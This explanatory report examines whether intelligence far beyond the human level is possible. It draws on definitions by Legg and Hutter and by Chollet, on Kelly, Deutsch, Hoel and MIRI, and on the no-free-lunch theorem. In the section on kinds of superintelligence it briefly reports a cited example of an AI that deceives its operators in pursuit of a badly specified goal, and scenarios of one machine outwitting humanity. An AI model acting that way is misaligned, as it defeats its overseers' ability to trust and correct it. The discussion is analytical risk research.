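# Whether intelligence far beyond the human level is possible, and what superhuman game-playing shows about it

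## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) uses this description as its definition. Many warnings about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concern machines of this kind. Some sceptics doubt that such a machine can exist, or at least that it could be far more intelligent than people, because nature contains nothing like it. A common reply is that computers surpassed the best human players at chess and Go years ago.

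The sceptical case, the *argument from nature*, concerns *vastly superhuman intelligence*: superiority across virtually all cognitive tasks by a very large margin, which people often compare to the gap between humans and other animals. In steps, it runs like this:

1. Evolution has shaped animal minds for hundreds of millions of years, and no known creature is vastly more intelligent than a human.
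2. If vastly superhuman intelligence were possible, nature would probably have produced an example.
3. Therefore vastly superhuman intelligence is probably impossible.

A milder version stops at the claim that nobody has good reason to believe in such a thing. The reply takes a few more steps:

1. Computer programs play chess and Go far better than the best humans.
2. Nature never produced a creature that could do so.
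3. Therefore the lack of a natural example does not show that a level of performance is impossible.
4. If machines can far exceed people at these games, they can probably far exceed people at most other cognitive tasks.
5. Therefore vastly superhuman intelligence is probably possible.

Up to its third line, the reply is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to refute the general rule that whatever nature lacks cannot exist. But the sceptic can answer that playing chess well never helped an animal reproduce, so we shouldn't expect to find strong chess players in nature, whereas general intelligence has presumably helped many species. The absence of far greater intelligence in nature would then be better evidence of impossibility than the absence of superhuman chess players. The larger difficulty is generalising from games to everything else. Writers who expect machines to surpass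 the human level usually cite more than games as evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites superhuman results in Go, shogi and protein structure prediction, but also relies on the strong correlation between computing power and AI capabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) mentions game-playing only as one item alongside the physical constraints on brains and the variation in ability among humans and between species.

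### What "possible" means here

"Exists in nature" has two senses, and the argument from nature depends on both. It can mean that evolution produced something or, more loosely, that the laws of physics permit it. Jet engines and chess computers exist in nature only in the looser sense.

*We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (Miles, 2024), a magazine essay on evolutionary theory, slides from one sense to the other. Miles argues that group stability keeps the intelligence of most animals low, and that humans overcame this limit through language and culture. Miles adds that once culture holds large groups together, natural selection no longer acts on intelligence and so cannot make anyone smarter. This argument about evolution would support Miles's conclusion that humans are about as clever as natural selection can make a creature. But a few lines later Miles writes that intellects much higher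 than ours "cannot exist in this universe", which would be a claim about physics, and nothing in the biology supports it. Miles also worries that AI would lack compassion, but the supposed limit on intelligence plays no part in that discussion.

What people can define also differs from what physics allows, and from what engineers can build. A perpetual motion machine is easy to define but physically impossible. AIXI is a more instructive case. It is an ideal agent that always picks the action with the greatest expected future reward, taking every computable hypothesis about its surroundings into account. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives it a precise mathematical definition and points out that no computer can run it, because it depends on a quantity that no program can calculate. So a precise definition of superhuman intelligence does not show whether it could exist.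 And a machine that physics allows may still be too expensive to build, or require knowledge that nobody has.

Human brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible. Whether a digital computer can match them is a separate question. *The limits of the existence proof argument for general intelligence*, an online discussion, includes the objection that a brain's having some attribute does not show that a computer could have it. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* points out that anyone who accepts human-level machines but rejects superintelligent ones has to believe that the general intelligence of machines is limited to roughly the human level, which is a fairly specific claim about where the limit lies.

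Intelligence does have limits. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, lists the speed of light, the energy needed to erase information and the existence of problems that no program can solve, among others. It adds that we can rarely predict from such limits whether a particular ability, such as "curing" ageing, is out of reach.

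### Better at one thing, better at nearly everything

*Domain superiority* means performing better than the best humans at one task or a narrow family of tasks. *General superiority* means doing so across virtually all cognitive tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, distinguish the two by grading AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, for many writers a system about as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks.) A *narrow system* handles one task or a small set of tasks. The general systems in the table are those Morris and colleagues graded in September 2023.

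| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
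| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaZero, Stockfish, AlphaFold | None |

Deep Blue was IBM's chess computer, and AlphaGo was DeepMind's Go program. AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, plays chess, shogi and Go. Stockfish is a chess program, and AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. All of these are in the narrow column. The general column is out of date because language models have improved greatly. In 2026 Genewein and colleagues described current models as superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to count as AGI.

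Morris and colleagues' scale stops at "better than all humans", so it puts a program that narrowly beats the world champion in the same category as one that would never lose a game to any human. The scale can therefore be used to establish that a system is superhuman, but it does not measure the size of the margin, which is what "vastly" refers to in the argument from nature.

Genewein and colleagues specify how far above human level a system must be to count as artificial superintelligence, or ASI. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The hypothetical experts have only the technology of 2010, so they cannot win by building a superintelligence of their own and handing over the work. The system must meet this standard on virtually all tasks, and the report explicitly excludes AlphaGo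 and AlphaFold for this reason. The standard is far higher than the report's standard for AGI, which is based on the median human. A machine as good as a human expert at everything would fall between the two, and Genewein and colleagues allow that it would arguably be a lesser form of superintelligence.

### Two definitions of intelligence

So far in this report, "intelligence" has meant little more than doing well at cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about whether to define it by performance itself or by the learning that produces that performance.

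Legg and Hutter count performance. They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turn the phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule that takes the history so far and returns the next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards. Chess, with a reward for winning, is one example.
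- $E$ is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit needed to describe the environment. It is about one thousandth for an environment that takes 10 bits to describe and about one millionth for one that takes 20. Some such scheme is unavoidable because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial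 Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The dispute matters because changing the weights can change which of two agents with different strengths ranks higher.

Deep Blue does badly on this measure. It collects nearly all the available reward at chess, but chess is only one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in all the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off, takes the best-looking one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. They also note that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would need its engineers to adapt it.

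Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, puts the weight on learning: a system is intelligent to the extent that it acquires new skills efficiently. In outline, each task contributes

$$\text{expected value of} \quad \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Chollet then averages over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to the valuable ones. Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it gets in training. Generalization difficulty measures how far success in new situations depends on going beyond the simplest behaviour that worked in training. The formula divides by priors and experience because developers can reach almost any level of skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or practice data. A human grandmaster must have learned chess with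 a general ability to learn, so the skill is good evidence of intelligence, but Chollet argues that it isn't good evidence in a machine that reached the same strength another way.

An invented example shows how the two definitions can give different results. Two systems, A and B, play three simple card games. Each game lasts 100 rounds, and each win earns one hundredth of a point, so the maximum score per game is 1. A needed a million rounds of practice at each game to get good, and now wins 95 rounds in 100. B has never seen the games. In each, it wins 10 of the first 20 rounds while it learns the game, then plays as well as A and wins 76 of the remaining 80, for a total of 86.

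If the shortest descriptions of the games take 2, 3 and 4 bits (unrealistically short, but it keeps the arithmetic simple), the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, which add up to 0.4375. Over these three games, Legg and Hutter's formula gives A a score of 0.95 × 0.4375, about 0.416, and B a score of 0.86 × 0.4375, about 0.376. A scores higher because the formula measures reward during the test, not how the agent acquired its skill. By Chollet's definition, B is much more intelligent if both systems began with the same built-in knowledge, because B reached the same skill at the same games after 20 rounds of each, while A needed a million.

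If the test adds a thousand games that neither system has seen, A has to start again while B learns each one in 20 rounds, and B soon leads on Legg and Hutter's formula too. The actual formula covers every computable environment, so it ultimately rewards learning. The two definitions differ most when a test covers only what a system has already practised, as tests of game-playing programs usually do. On either definition, strength at one game is by itself little evidence of general intelligence, so the reply to the argument from nature needs separate support for its step from games to other tasks.

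Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale and would measure intelligence only over tasks that matter to humans. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject both approaches as accounts of general intelligence. They argue that no system with finite resources could do well across all computable tasks, and that an ability confined to human concerns should not be called "general".

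### Kinds of superintelligence, and why the margin matters

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide, summarizes them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group or individual. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that are beyond humans in practice, much as human thought is beyond other animals. The argument from nature is strongest against quality superintelligence. Someone could doubt that minds of a higher quality are possible and still accept that a mind like ours might run a thousand times faster, or in a million copies.

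If vastly superhuman intelligence is impossible, then catastrophic scenarios in which one machine outwits all of humanity as easily as people outwit chimpanzees rest on a false premise. Other arguments for concern assume much less capable systems. Morris and colleagues expect many worries about extreme risk to arise at their "Exceptional" level as well as at superintelligence. A general system reaches the "Exceptional" level by matching the top 1% of skilled adults on most tasks. Their example is an AI that outperforms its operators across a broad range of tasks and deceives them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. The number of systems could matter too. Genewein and colleagues observe that more copies of one system would not make any single copy more intelligent, but that an organization of such copies might be far more capable than its members.

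## The view that human intelligence may be close to the limit

Some sceptics accept that a machine could be more intelligent than a person but doubt that it could be much more intelligent, because they suspect that human minds are already close to the best possible. If they are right, that would explain why nature contains no far greater mind. Three writers have made well-known cases for such a limit. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues from the premise that everything physical is finite, the AI researcher François Chollet from an upper bound on how efficiently anything can learn, and the physicist David Deutsch from the idea that humans can already understand anything that can be explained.

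### A limit exists, but where?

In an April 2017 essay, Kelly argues that people who expect superhuman AI assume, without evidence, that intelligence has an infinite scale. Kelly writes that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as science knows, so reason is presumably finite too. Kelly asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?", and adds that the limit might also be only a short distance above us.

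The first step is sound, though one example is doubtful because cosmologists don't know whether space is infinite. Any real mind has a finite amount of matter, energy and time to work with, and the physical limits that Genewein and colleagues list lead to the same conclusion. Someone who expects superintelligence can accept all of this.

The second step, that the limit may be near us, does not follow from the first, because the fact that a quantity is finite is no evidence about where its limit lies. Speed is one of Kelly's own examples. The fastest sprinters reach about 12 metres per second and a diving peregrine falcon about 100, while light travels at about 300 million, some three million times as fast as the falcon. Intelligence may have far less room to increase than that.

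Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded that is concerned with risks from advanced AI. The reply uses the phrase "bounded, therefore harmless" for the mistake of treating any limit as reassuring. A supernova's heat is finite, but a flame-resistant suit wouldn't protect anyone from it. Yudkowsky also asks why humans should be at the upper bound of scientific ability any more than chimpanzees were. A chimpanzee able to ask Kelly's question would have had the same grounds for asking it, and the answer would have been that the limit was higher.

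Kelly could still say that the burden of proof lies with those who predict vastly superhuman minds. That is a fair point, but a lack of evidence on both sides would leave the location of the limit unknown, not make a limit near us likely. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, argues against such a limit on the historical ground that people once wrongly believed they stood at the centre of the universe and at the end point of evolution. Those mistakes are weak evidence about the limits of thought, but they give some reason to distrust a guess that puts our own species at the top.

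Kelly also asked AI experts for evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially. The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so exponential growth in both adds levels at a steady rate. Kelly concluded that only the inputs were growing exponentially. But steeply rising requirements can slow progress far below or far above the human level, so they don't show that the limit is near the human level.

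### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

Chollet argued for tighter limits in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), two years before publishing the formal definition of intelligence described in the previous section. An intelligence explosion is a scenario in which an AI slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still, until machines are far more intelligent than people. Chollet's main objection is that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture as well as a brain, so improving the brain alone achieves little. According to Chollet, children who grow up in the wild do not develop human intelligence, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. He also argues that people with extremely high IQs rarely solve major unsolved problems, let alone take over the world.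 Chollet infers that a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a smart person does today.

The point about IQ assumes that differences between people show how much difference a better brain could make. MIRI replies that people are too alike for that. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other brains or 10,000 times faster. He also could not have had much mental machinery that other people lack, because sexual reproduction shuffles genes. If an ability needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, about one person in a thousand has all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to build on. Complex abilities therefore tend to be common to a whole species. In *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, an online forum discussion of Chollet's essay, one participant suggests that the gap between humans and animals is a better guide to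 what differences between brains can do. That seems right, although the gap doesn't show whether another one of the same size is possible.

MIRI offers Go as a counterexample. No human could have worked out the game's strategy alone and then beaten the strongest professionals, who draw on centuries of knowledge. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned without any human games, did this in three days. So the best human performance is not the limit in every domain, and anyone who thinks it is the limit for general intelligence has to explain why that case is different. One obvious answer is that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike most of life.

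These replies don't refute Chollet's claim that minds need tools and a culture, but that claim limits AI only if AI has to do without them. Morning Coffee accepts that intelligence develops together with a body and an environment, and calls this "a recipe, not a restriction", since engineers can connect AI systems to the internet, to laboratories and to one another. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so their situation is very different from that of a child raised in the wild.

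The essay has a more mathematical argument too. According to the no free lunch theorem, no method of solving problems does better than random guessing on average across all possible problems. Chollet concludes that there is no such thing as general intelligence, only intelligence specialized for particular problems. MIRI answers with an example about predicting coin flips. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple formula for learning how biased a coin is. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives

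$$P(\text{next flip is heads}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After four heads and no tails, for instance, Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads at 5/6. Suppose the sequence repeats heads, tails, tails without end. Someone who guesses at random is right half the time. Someone who follows Laplace's rule soon puts the probability of heads near one third, so they always guess tails and are right two times in three. Someone who notices the cycle is right every time. On average across all possible sequences, the three do equally well, because for every sequence that continues a pattern there is another that breaks it. But the world is full of patterns that continue, so some predictors are more general than others in it.

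MIRI ranks Solomonoff induction above the human predictor. This method covers every computable explanation of the data and gives simpler ones more weight, much as Legg and Hutter's formula does with environments. It can learn any pattern that a reasonably short program generates. Like AIXI, it is an ideal that no computer can run, so any real machine will fall short of it. The coin example also gives some support to Chollet's side, because a person already scores 100% on the repeating sequence and the ideal predictor could improve on that only by spotting the cycle a little sooner. It would do far better than people on sequences whose rule they cannot see, such as digits that a short program has scrambled until they look random. How much room there is above humans therefore depends on how many of the patterns that matter are ones people cannot see.

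Finally, Chollet argues that science has advanced at a roughly linear rate even though the resources going into it have grown exponentially. He attributes this to new bottlenecks that keep appearing and to the difficulty of coordinating larger groups. The forum participant who objects to the argument from IQ considers these bottlenecks the only valid argument in the essay. MIRI broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear but blames human institutions, and cites the world economy as a complex system that has grown exponentially.

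Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who responded to Chollet's essay in December 2017, agrees that the individuals who changed history typically needed more than intelligence. His example is William James Sidis, a celebrated child prodigy whose life turned out rather sadly. But Barak disagrees with Chollet about science, which he thinks has been accelerating because each advance supplies tools for the next. Computer simulations help physicists, for example, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. Barak adds that simulating a population of even average humans, in greater numbers and at higher speed, would speed up discovery. This is a strong reply to Chollet on the pace of progress because it doesn't require any single mind to be better than ours, but that also means it leaves open whether one could be.

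### The ball and the tower

In posts from March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith reproduces on the blog Noahpinion, Chollet's main argument was that intelligence has a limit. Chollet called it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and wrote that many people instead treat it as an unbounded quantity like height and imagine a future AI with an IQ of 10,000. Chollet compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because once a ball is nearly spherical, further improvement is marginal.

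The image fits Chollet's 2019 definition, by which a system is more intelligent if it gains more skill from less experience and built-in knowledge. Learning anything requires some information, so there must be a best possible ratio of skill to information. Suppose we call this ratio 1 and an ideal learner needs 80 examples to master some skill.

| Efficiency | Examples needed | Greatest possible gain in efficiency |
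|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | None |
| 0.8 | 100 | 1.25 times |
| 0.1 | 800 | 10 times |
| 0.001 | 80,000 | 1,000 times |

If the cap is 1, a learner at 0.8 can improve by at most a quarter, while one at 0.001 can improve a thousandfold. Chollet's opponents can therefore accept his comparison of intelligence to the roundness of a ball, which has a limit, and still expect vastly superhuman intelligence, as long as they think humans are far below that limit. They dispute his claim that humans are already fairly close to it.

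Chollet concedes that even smart individuals "aren't quite at the optimal bound yet", but gives no figure for how far below it they are. The gap would be hard to measure because the formal version of his definition relies on the lengths of the shortest programs that solve a task, which no program can calculate in general. The size of the gap also depends on how much built-in knowledge one credits to humans. A child can learn to recognize a dog from a few examples, but does so with a brain produced by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Counting more of that inheritance as prior knowledge lowers the child's measured efficiency.

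In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a 2026 blog post replying to Chollet, Towell nevertheless accepts that humans are close to optimal at learning from few examples. Towell's evidence is that people score about 85% on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to test this ability. This evidence is weak, because a person devised the puzzles for people to solve, and a test on which people already do well cannot show how much better an ideal learner would do on harder material.

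Towell objects that a ball can be round in some places and flat in others. Drawing on the no free lunch theorem, Towell argues that a learner can be optimal only for a particular range of problems. Human minds suit the problems our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a small social group or planning a short series of steps with a tool, but may be far below the best possible on problems with a very different structure. On this argument, the theorem that Chollet cited in 2017 counts against the 2026 posts, because if all intelligence is specialized, being near the optimum for human problems is little evidence of being near it for others.

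### Notebooks, crowds and computers

Chollet also concedes that machines will have greater processing speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But the posts describe these as "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools", such as notebooks, databases and calculators. For Chollet, the relevant comparison is therefore between a machine and people with tools. If the tools make up most of the difference, the machine's remaining lead is small.

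Towell considers this the weakest point in the argument. A notebook adds storage but doesn't enlarge working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once and see how they relate. Towell puts its capacity at about seven items. Someone who writes down 500 variables can look up any of them but still has to think about them a few at a time. There are about 1.5 quadrillion ways to choose seven variables out of 500, and some patterns don't show up in any group of seven. Towell's example is protein folding, in which each part of the molecule affects the others. Researchers with supercomputers struggled with it for decades before AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes.

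Working memory may be less of a barrier than Towell suggests. If a light comes on only when an even number of 500 switches are up, someone who sees any seven of the switches, or even 499, learns nothing about whether the light is on. But a person who knows the rule can go along the row one switch at a time, remembering only whether the count so far is even or odd, and get the right answer. A narrow working memory does not stop people from applying a rule that involves hundreds of variables, although it can make such a rule very hard to discover. Some patterns may also have no short rule that anyone could write down.

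AlphaFold also shows that Chollet's claim is ambiguous, because people built AlphaFold and use it, so one could call it an externalized cognitive tool. If advanced AI counts as a tool, humans with tools will always keep up with AI, simply by definition. The claim is informative only if advanced AI doesn't count, and then AlphaFold is evidence against it. AlphaFold isn't much evidence against the ball analogy, however, because it learned from a large number of protein structures that laboratories had determined by experiment. It succeeded by processing a lot of data, not by learning efficiently.

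In a July 2026 post, Smith takes a position between the two. Smith agrees that individual intelligence may have diminishing returns. A year earlier, Smith had suggested that humans might be near the theoretical maximum at a few things, such as finding patterns in sparse data and putting them into words. Smith wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when discussing where to have lunch. Smith therefore thinks machines might never be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs.

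Smith disagrees with Chollet about what groups of people with computers can do. Before a group can use an idea, someone has to grasp it and explain it to the others in words. Smith suggests that parts of the world may follow "cloud laws", regularities that are too diffuse for any person to intuit or communicate but that a machine could still exploit. The main example is language. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind human communication with little success, and then language models learned to produce fluent text without anyone finding the rules. Smith concludes that if economies, plasmas or turbulent air follow similar laws, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of humans with pre-AI tools can approach AI's level in science. The existence of such laws is still conjecture for most of these fields, but language is at least one such case.

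MIRI cites a chess game in which the world champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters. MIRI's explanation is that human speech is too slow a link for thousands of brains to match one that is somewhat better. One game is weak evidence, and better-organized teams can do much more than a crowd of volunteers. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that numbers can always make up for a difference in individual ability.

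### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch holds that something similar is true of explanations. Another mind might think faster or hold more in memory, but people could make up such differences with technology. On this view, no mind could have ideas that are closed to us as physics is closed to a dog. Deutsch regards the belief in truths forever beyond our understanding as no better than a belief in the supernatural.

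MIRI asks anyone who argues against superhuman intelligence why the same argument doesn't show that humans can't be far more capable than chimpanzees. Deutsch can answer that humans are universal explainers and chimpanzees are not. On this view, crossing that threshold made an enormous difference, and there is no second threshold because an explainer can't be more than universal.

It is less clear that humans are universal in the required sense. A person with pencil and paper can follow the steps of any computer program without understanding why it works. Deutsch needs the stronger claim that a person could also understand whatever any other mind understands. An explanation might have too many interdependent parts for a human to grasp as a whole, as Towell suspects of protein folding. Deutsch would answer that we could add memory, but if notebooks aren't enough, the extra memory has to go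 into the brain itself. The claim would then be about what humans could become, and people as they are now might still be unable to understand the explanation.

Even if Deutsch is right that other minds can differ from ours only in speed and memory, Kelly's argument suggests that those differences may matter a great deal. Kelly points out that computers are equivalent given infinite time and memory, but no real computer has either. He aims this at people who expect to build human-like minds in silicon, but it applies just as well to Deutsch. If a chess program does a billion arithmetic operations to choose a move, a person doing the same calculation by hand at one operation per second would need almost 32 years per move. Anyone with enough paper could in principle play as well as the best program, but would lose in practice because the calculation takes too long.

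Speed also adds far more than efficiency in the example of the capped learner. A person with an efficiency of 0.8 who works through 100 examples a day learns as much as an ideal learner would from 80. A machine with the same efficiency but a thousand times the speed learns as much each day as an ideal learner would from 80,000. Perfect efficiency would raise that to 100,000. If enough examples are available, nearly all of the machine's lead comes from speed, an advantage that Chollet and Deutsch both concede.

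MIRI gives the example of showing someone in 1517 the design of an air conditioner. That person could not have recognized it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the pressure of a gas is related to its temperature. A few lessons could have explained it, so this is the kind of gap in knowledge that Deutsch thinks people can always close. But people took centuries to close it. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than ours would do 500 years of thinking in six months, so people might never catch up with it even if they could understand each of its discoveries.

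Thinking is only part of research, however. Kelly notes that experiments on living things take days, months or years because no amount of intelligence can speed up a cell's metabolism. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much this matters. If waiting takes up a share $w$ of the time a project needs, and everything else becomes a thousand times faster, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{w + (1-w)/1000}$$

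If thinking becomes a thousand times faster but half of a project's original time was spent waiting, the project goes just under twice as fast. With 10% spent waiting it goes about 10 times as fast, and with 2% about 48 times. MIRI similarly guesses that if AI researchers ran a thousand times faster in a simulation, with access to computers but no new physics or biology experiments, AI might progress only 50 times faster. A thousandfold speed advantage could therefore be overwhelming in mathematics, where there is little to wait for, and modest in a field that depends on long clinical trials.

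## The view that no mind can be better at everything

Chollet's comparison with a ball still treats intelligence as a single quantity that some minds have more of than others. Other sceptics doubt that such a quantity exists. They think a mind is a bundle of separate abilities, and that improving some usually makes others worse. On this view, domain superiority is common and unsurprising, while general superiority is either unreachable or too vague to mean anything.

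Kelly makes this case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the 2017 essay that also asks whether humans might be at the limit of intelligence. He objects to picturing intelligence as a ladder with small animals at the bottom, humans higher up and AI above them. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because zoologists have many measures of particular kinds of thinking but none of intelligence as a whole. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Machines are also already better than people at some kinds of thinking, such as arithmetic.

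Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept and that "no one entity will do all we do better". Kelly bases the second claim on the engineering rule that no design can be the best possible in every respect, so a multi-purpose tool does each job worse than a tool made for that job. Kelly notes that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class can beat people at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything.

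These two claims are hard to reconcile. If we can ask whether one entity does everything better than people, then "smarter than humans" has at least one clear meaning. The example of industrial machines is also ambiguous. Separate machines for lifting and cutting are usually cheaper than one machine that does both, so engineers have had little reason to build an all-purpose machine. The lack of one may be due more to low demand than to impossibility.

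### An organism fitter than every other

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel offers a biological version of the argument in an essay from July 2017, now in Hoel's newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel imagines a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than the fittest creature living there. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal known for its hardiness), multiply faster than any bacterium and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel argues that we can define such a creature but it could not exist, because a mutation that helps in one environment tends to hurt in others. Hoel thinks superintelligence is impossible for the same reason, and that no single brain or neural network could play perfect Go and also spot two matching pixels on a noisy screen, tell a funny story, factor enormous numbers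 and plan world domination.

Hoel's evidence from AI was that networks trained on one task were hard to adapt to another, and that no program did well across a whole set of video games in a study by the AI researcher Julian Togelius. This evidence is weaker now that single systems do well at many tasks. In a later note, Hoel accepts that they do and expects human-equivalent general AI within his lifetime, but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

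The comparison sets a much higher standard than superintelligence has to meet, because the superorganism must beat every species at that species' speciality, while a superintelligence only has to beat humans. Grey squirrels, for example, have displaced red squirrels from most of England without matching other species at their specialities. A machine could also be far better than people at nearly everything while falling far short of the system Hoel describes, which performs all functions perfectly.

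### The no-free-lunch theorem

Hoel calls the general idea a "No Free Lunch principle", after the theorem that Chollet used in 2017 to argue that there is no general intelligence. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved it for search problems, in which an algorithm tries out candidate solutions one at a time and looks for a good one. For any two search algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

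$$\sum_{f} P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_{f} P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $f$ is a problem, meaning a function that gives each candidate in a finite set $X$ a value from a finite set $Y$. The sum covers every such function and counts each one equally.
- An algorithm is a rule that picks the next candidate on the basis of the candidates tried so far and their values. It never tries the same candidate twice.
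- $m$ is the number of candidates tried.
- $d_m^y$ is a particular sequence of $m$ values that the search might turn up.

Across all possible problems, any given sequence of results occurs equally often whichever algorithm is used. Any score that depends only on the results therefore has the same average for every algorithm, so an algorithm that does better than another on some problems must do correspondingly worse on the rest. Wolpert had already proved similar theorems for learning from examples.

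A small example shows why this is true. Suppose there are three plots of land in a row, A, B and C, and each either contains gold (1) or doesn't (0), which makes eight possible layouts. Two prospectors can each dig two plots, and both start with A. The first expects gold to lie in seams, so if she finds gold in A she digs next to it in B, and if she doesn't she moves away to C. The second does the opposite, digging C if he finds gold in A and B if he doesn't.

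| Layout (A, B, C) | First prospector finds | Second prospector finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, then 1 | 0, then 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, then 1 | 0, then 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, then 0 | 1, then 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, then 0 | 1, then 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, then 1 | 1, then 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, then 1 | 1, then 1 |

Each prospector finds gold eight times, an average of once per layout, and gets every possible sequence of results exactly twice. This is true of any rule a prospector follows, because the rule and the results together determine which two plots she dug and what was in them. Only the third plot remains unknown, and it has two possible states, so exactly two layouts fit each sequence. In general, $|Y|^{|X|-m}$ functions fit each sequence of $m$ results. That number doesn't depend on the algorithm, which proves the theorem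 for any algorithm that makes no random choices. The theorem also covers random algorithms, because each is a mixture of non-random ones.

### What the theorem leaves open

If the world were a uniform draw from all possible functions, experience would be useless, and people would be no better at solving problems than lizards. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give $(N+1)/(n+1)$ as the average number of tries any algorithm would need to find one of the $n$ best among $N$ candidates. To find the single best of a million candidates, every algorithm would need about 500,000 tries on average, no better than picking at random.

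A reader commented below Hoel's essay that the theorem doesn't stop humans from outperforming lizards at a huge variety of problems. The reader suggested that there may be a boundary at which improving one ability always worsens another, but that humans could be a long way from it. The reader also noted that software can reorganize itself for the task at hand, which bodies can't easily do. A computer can therefore change its trade-offs by loading a different program.

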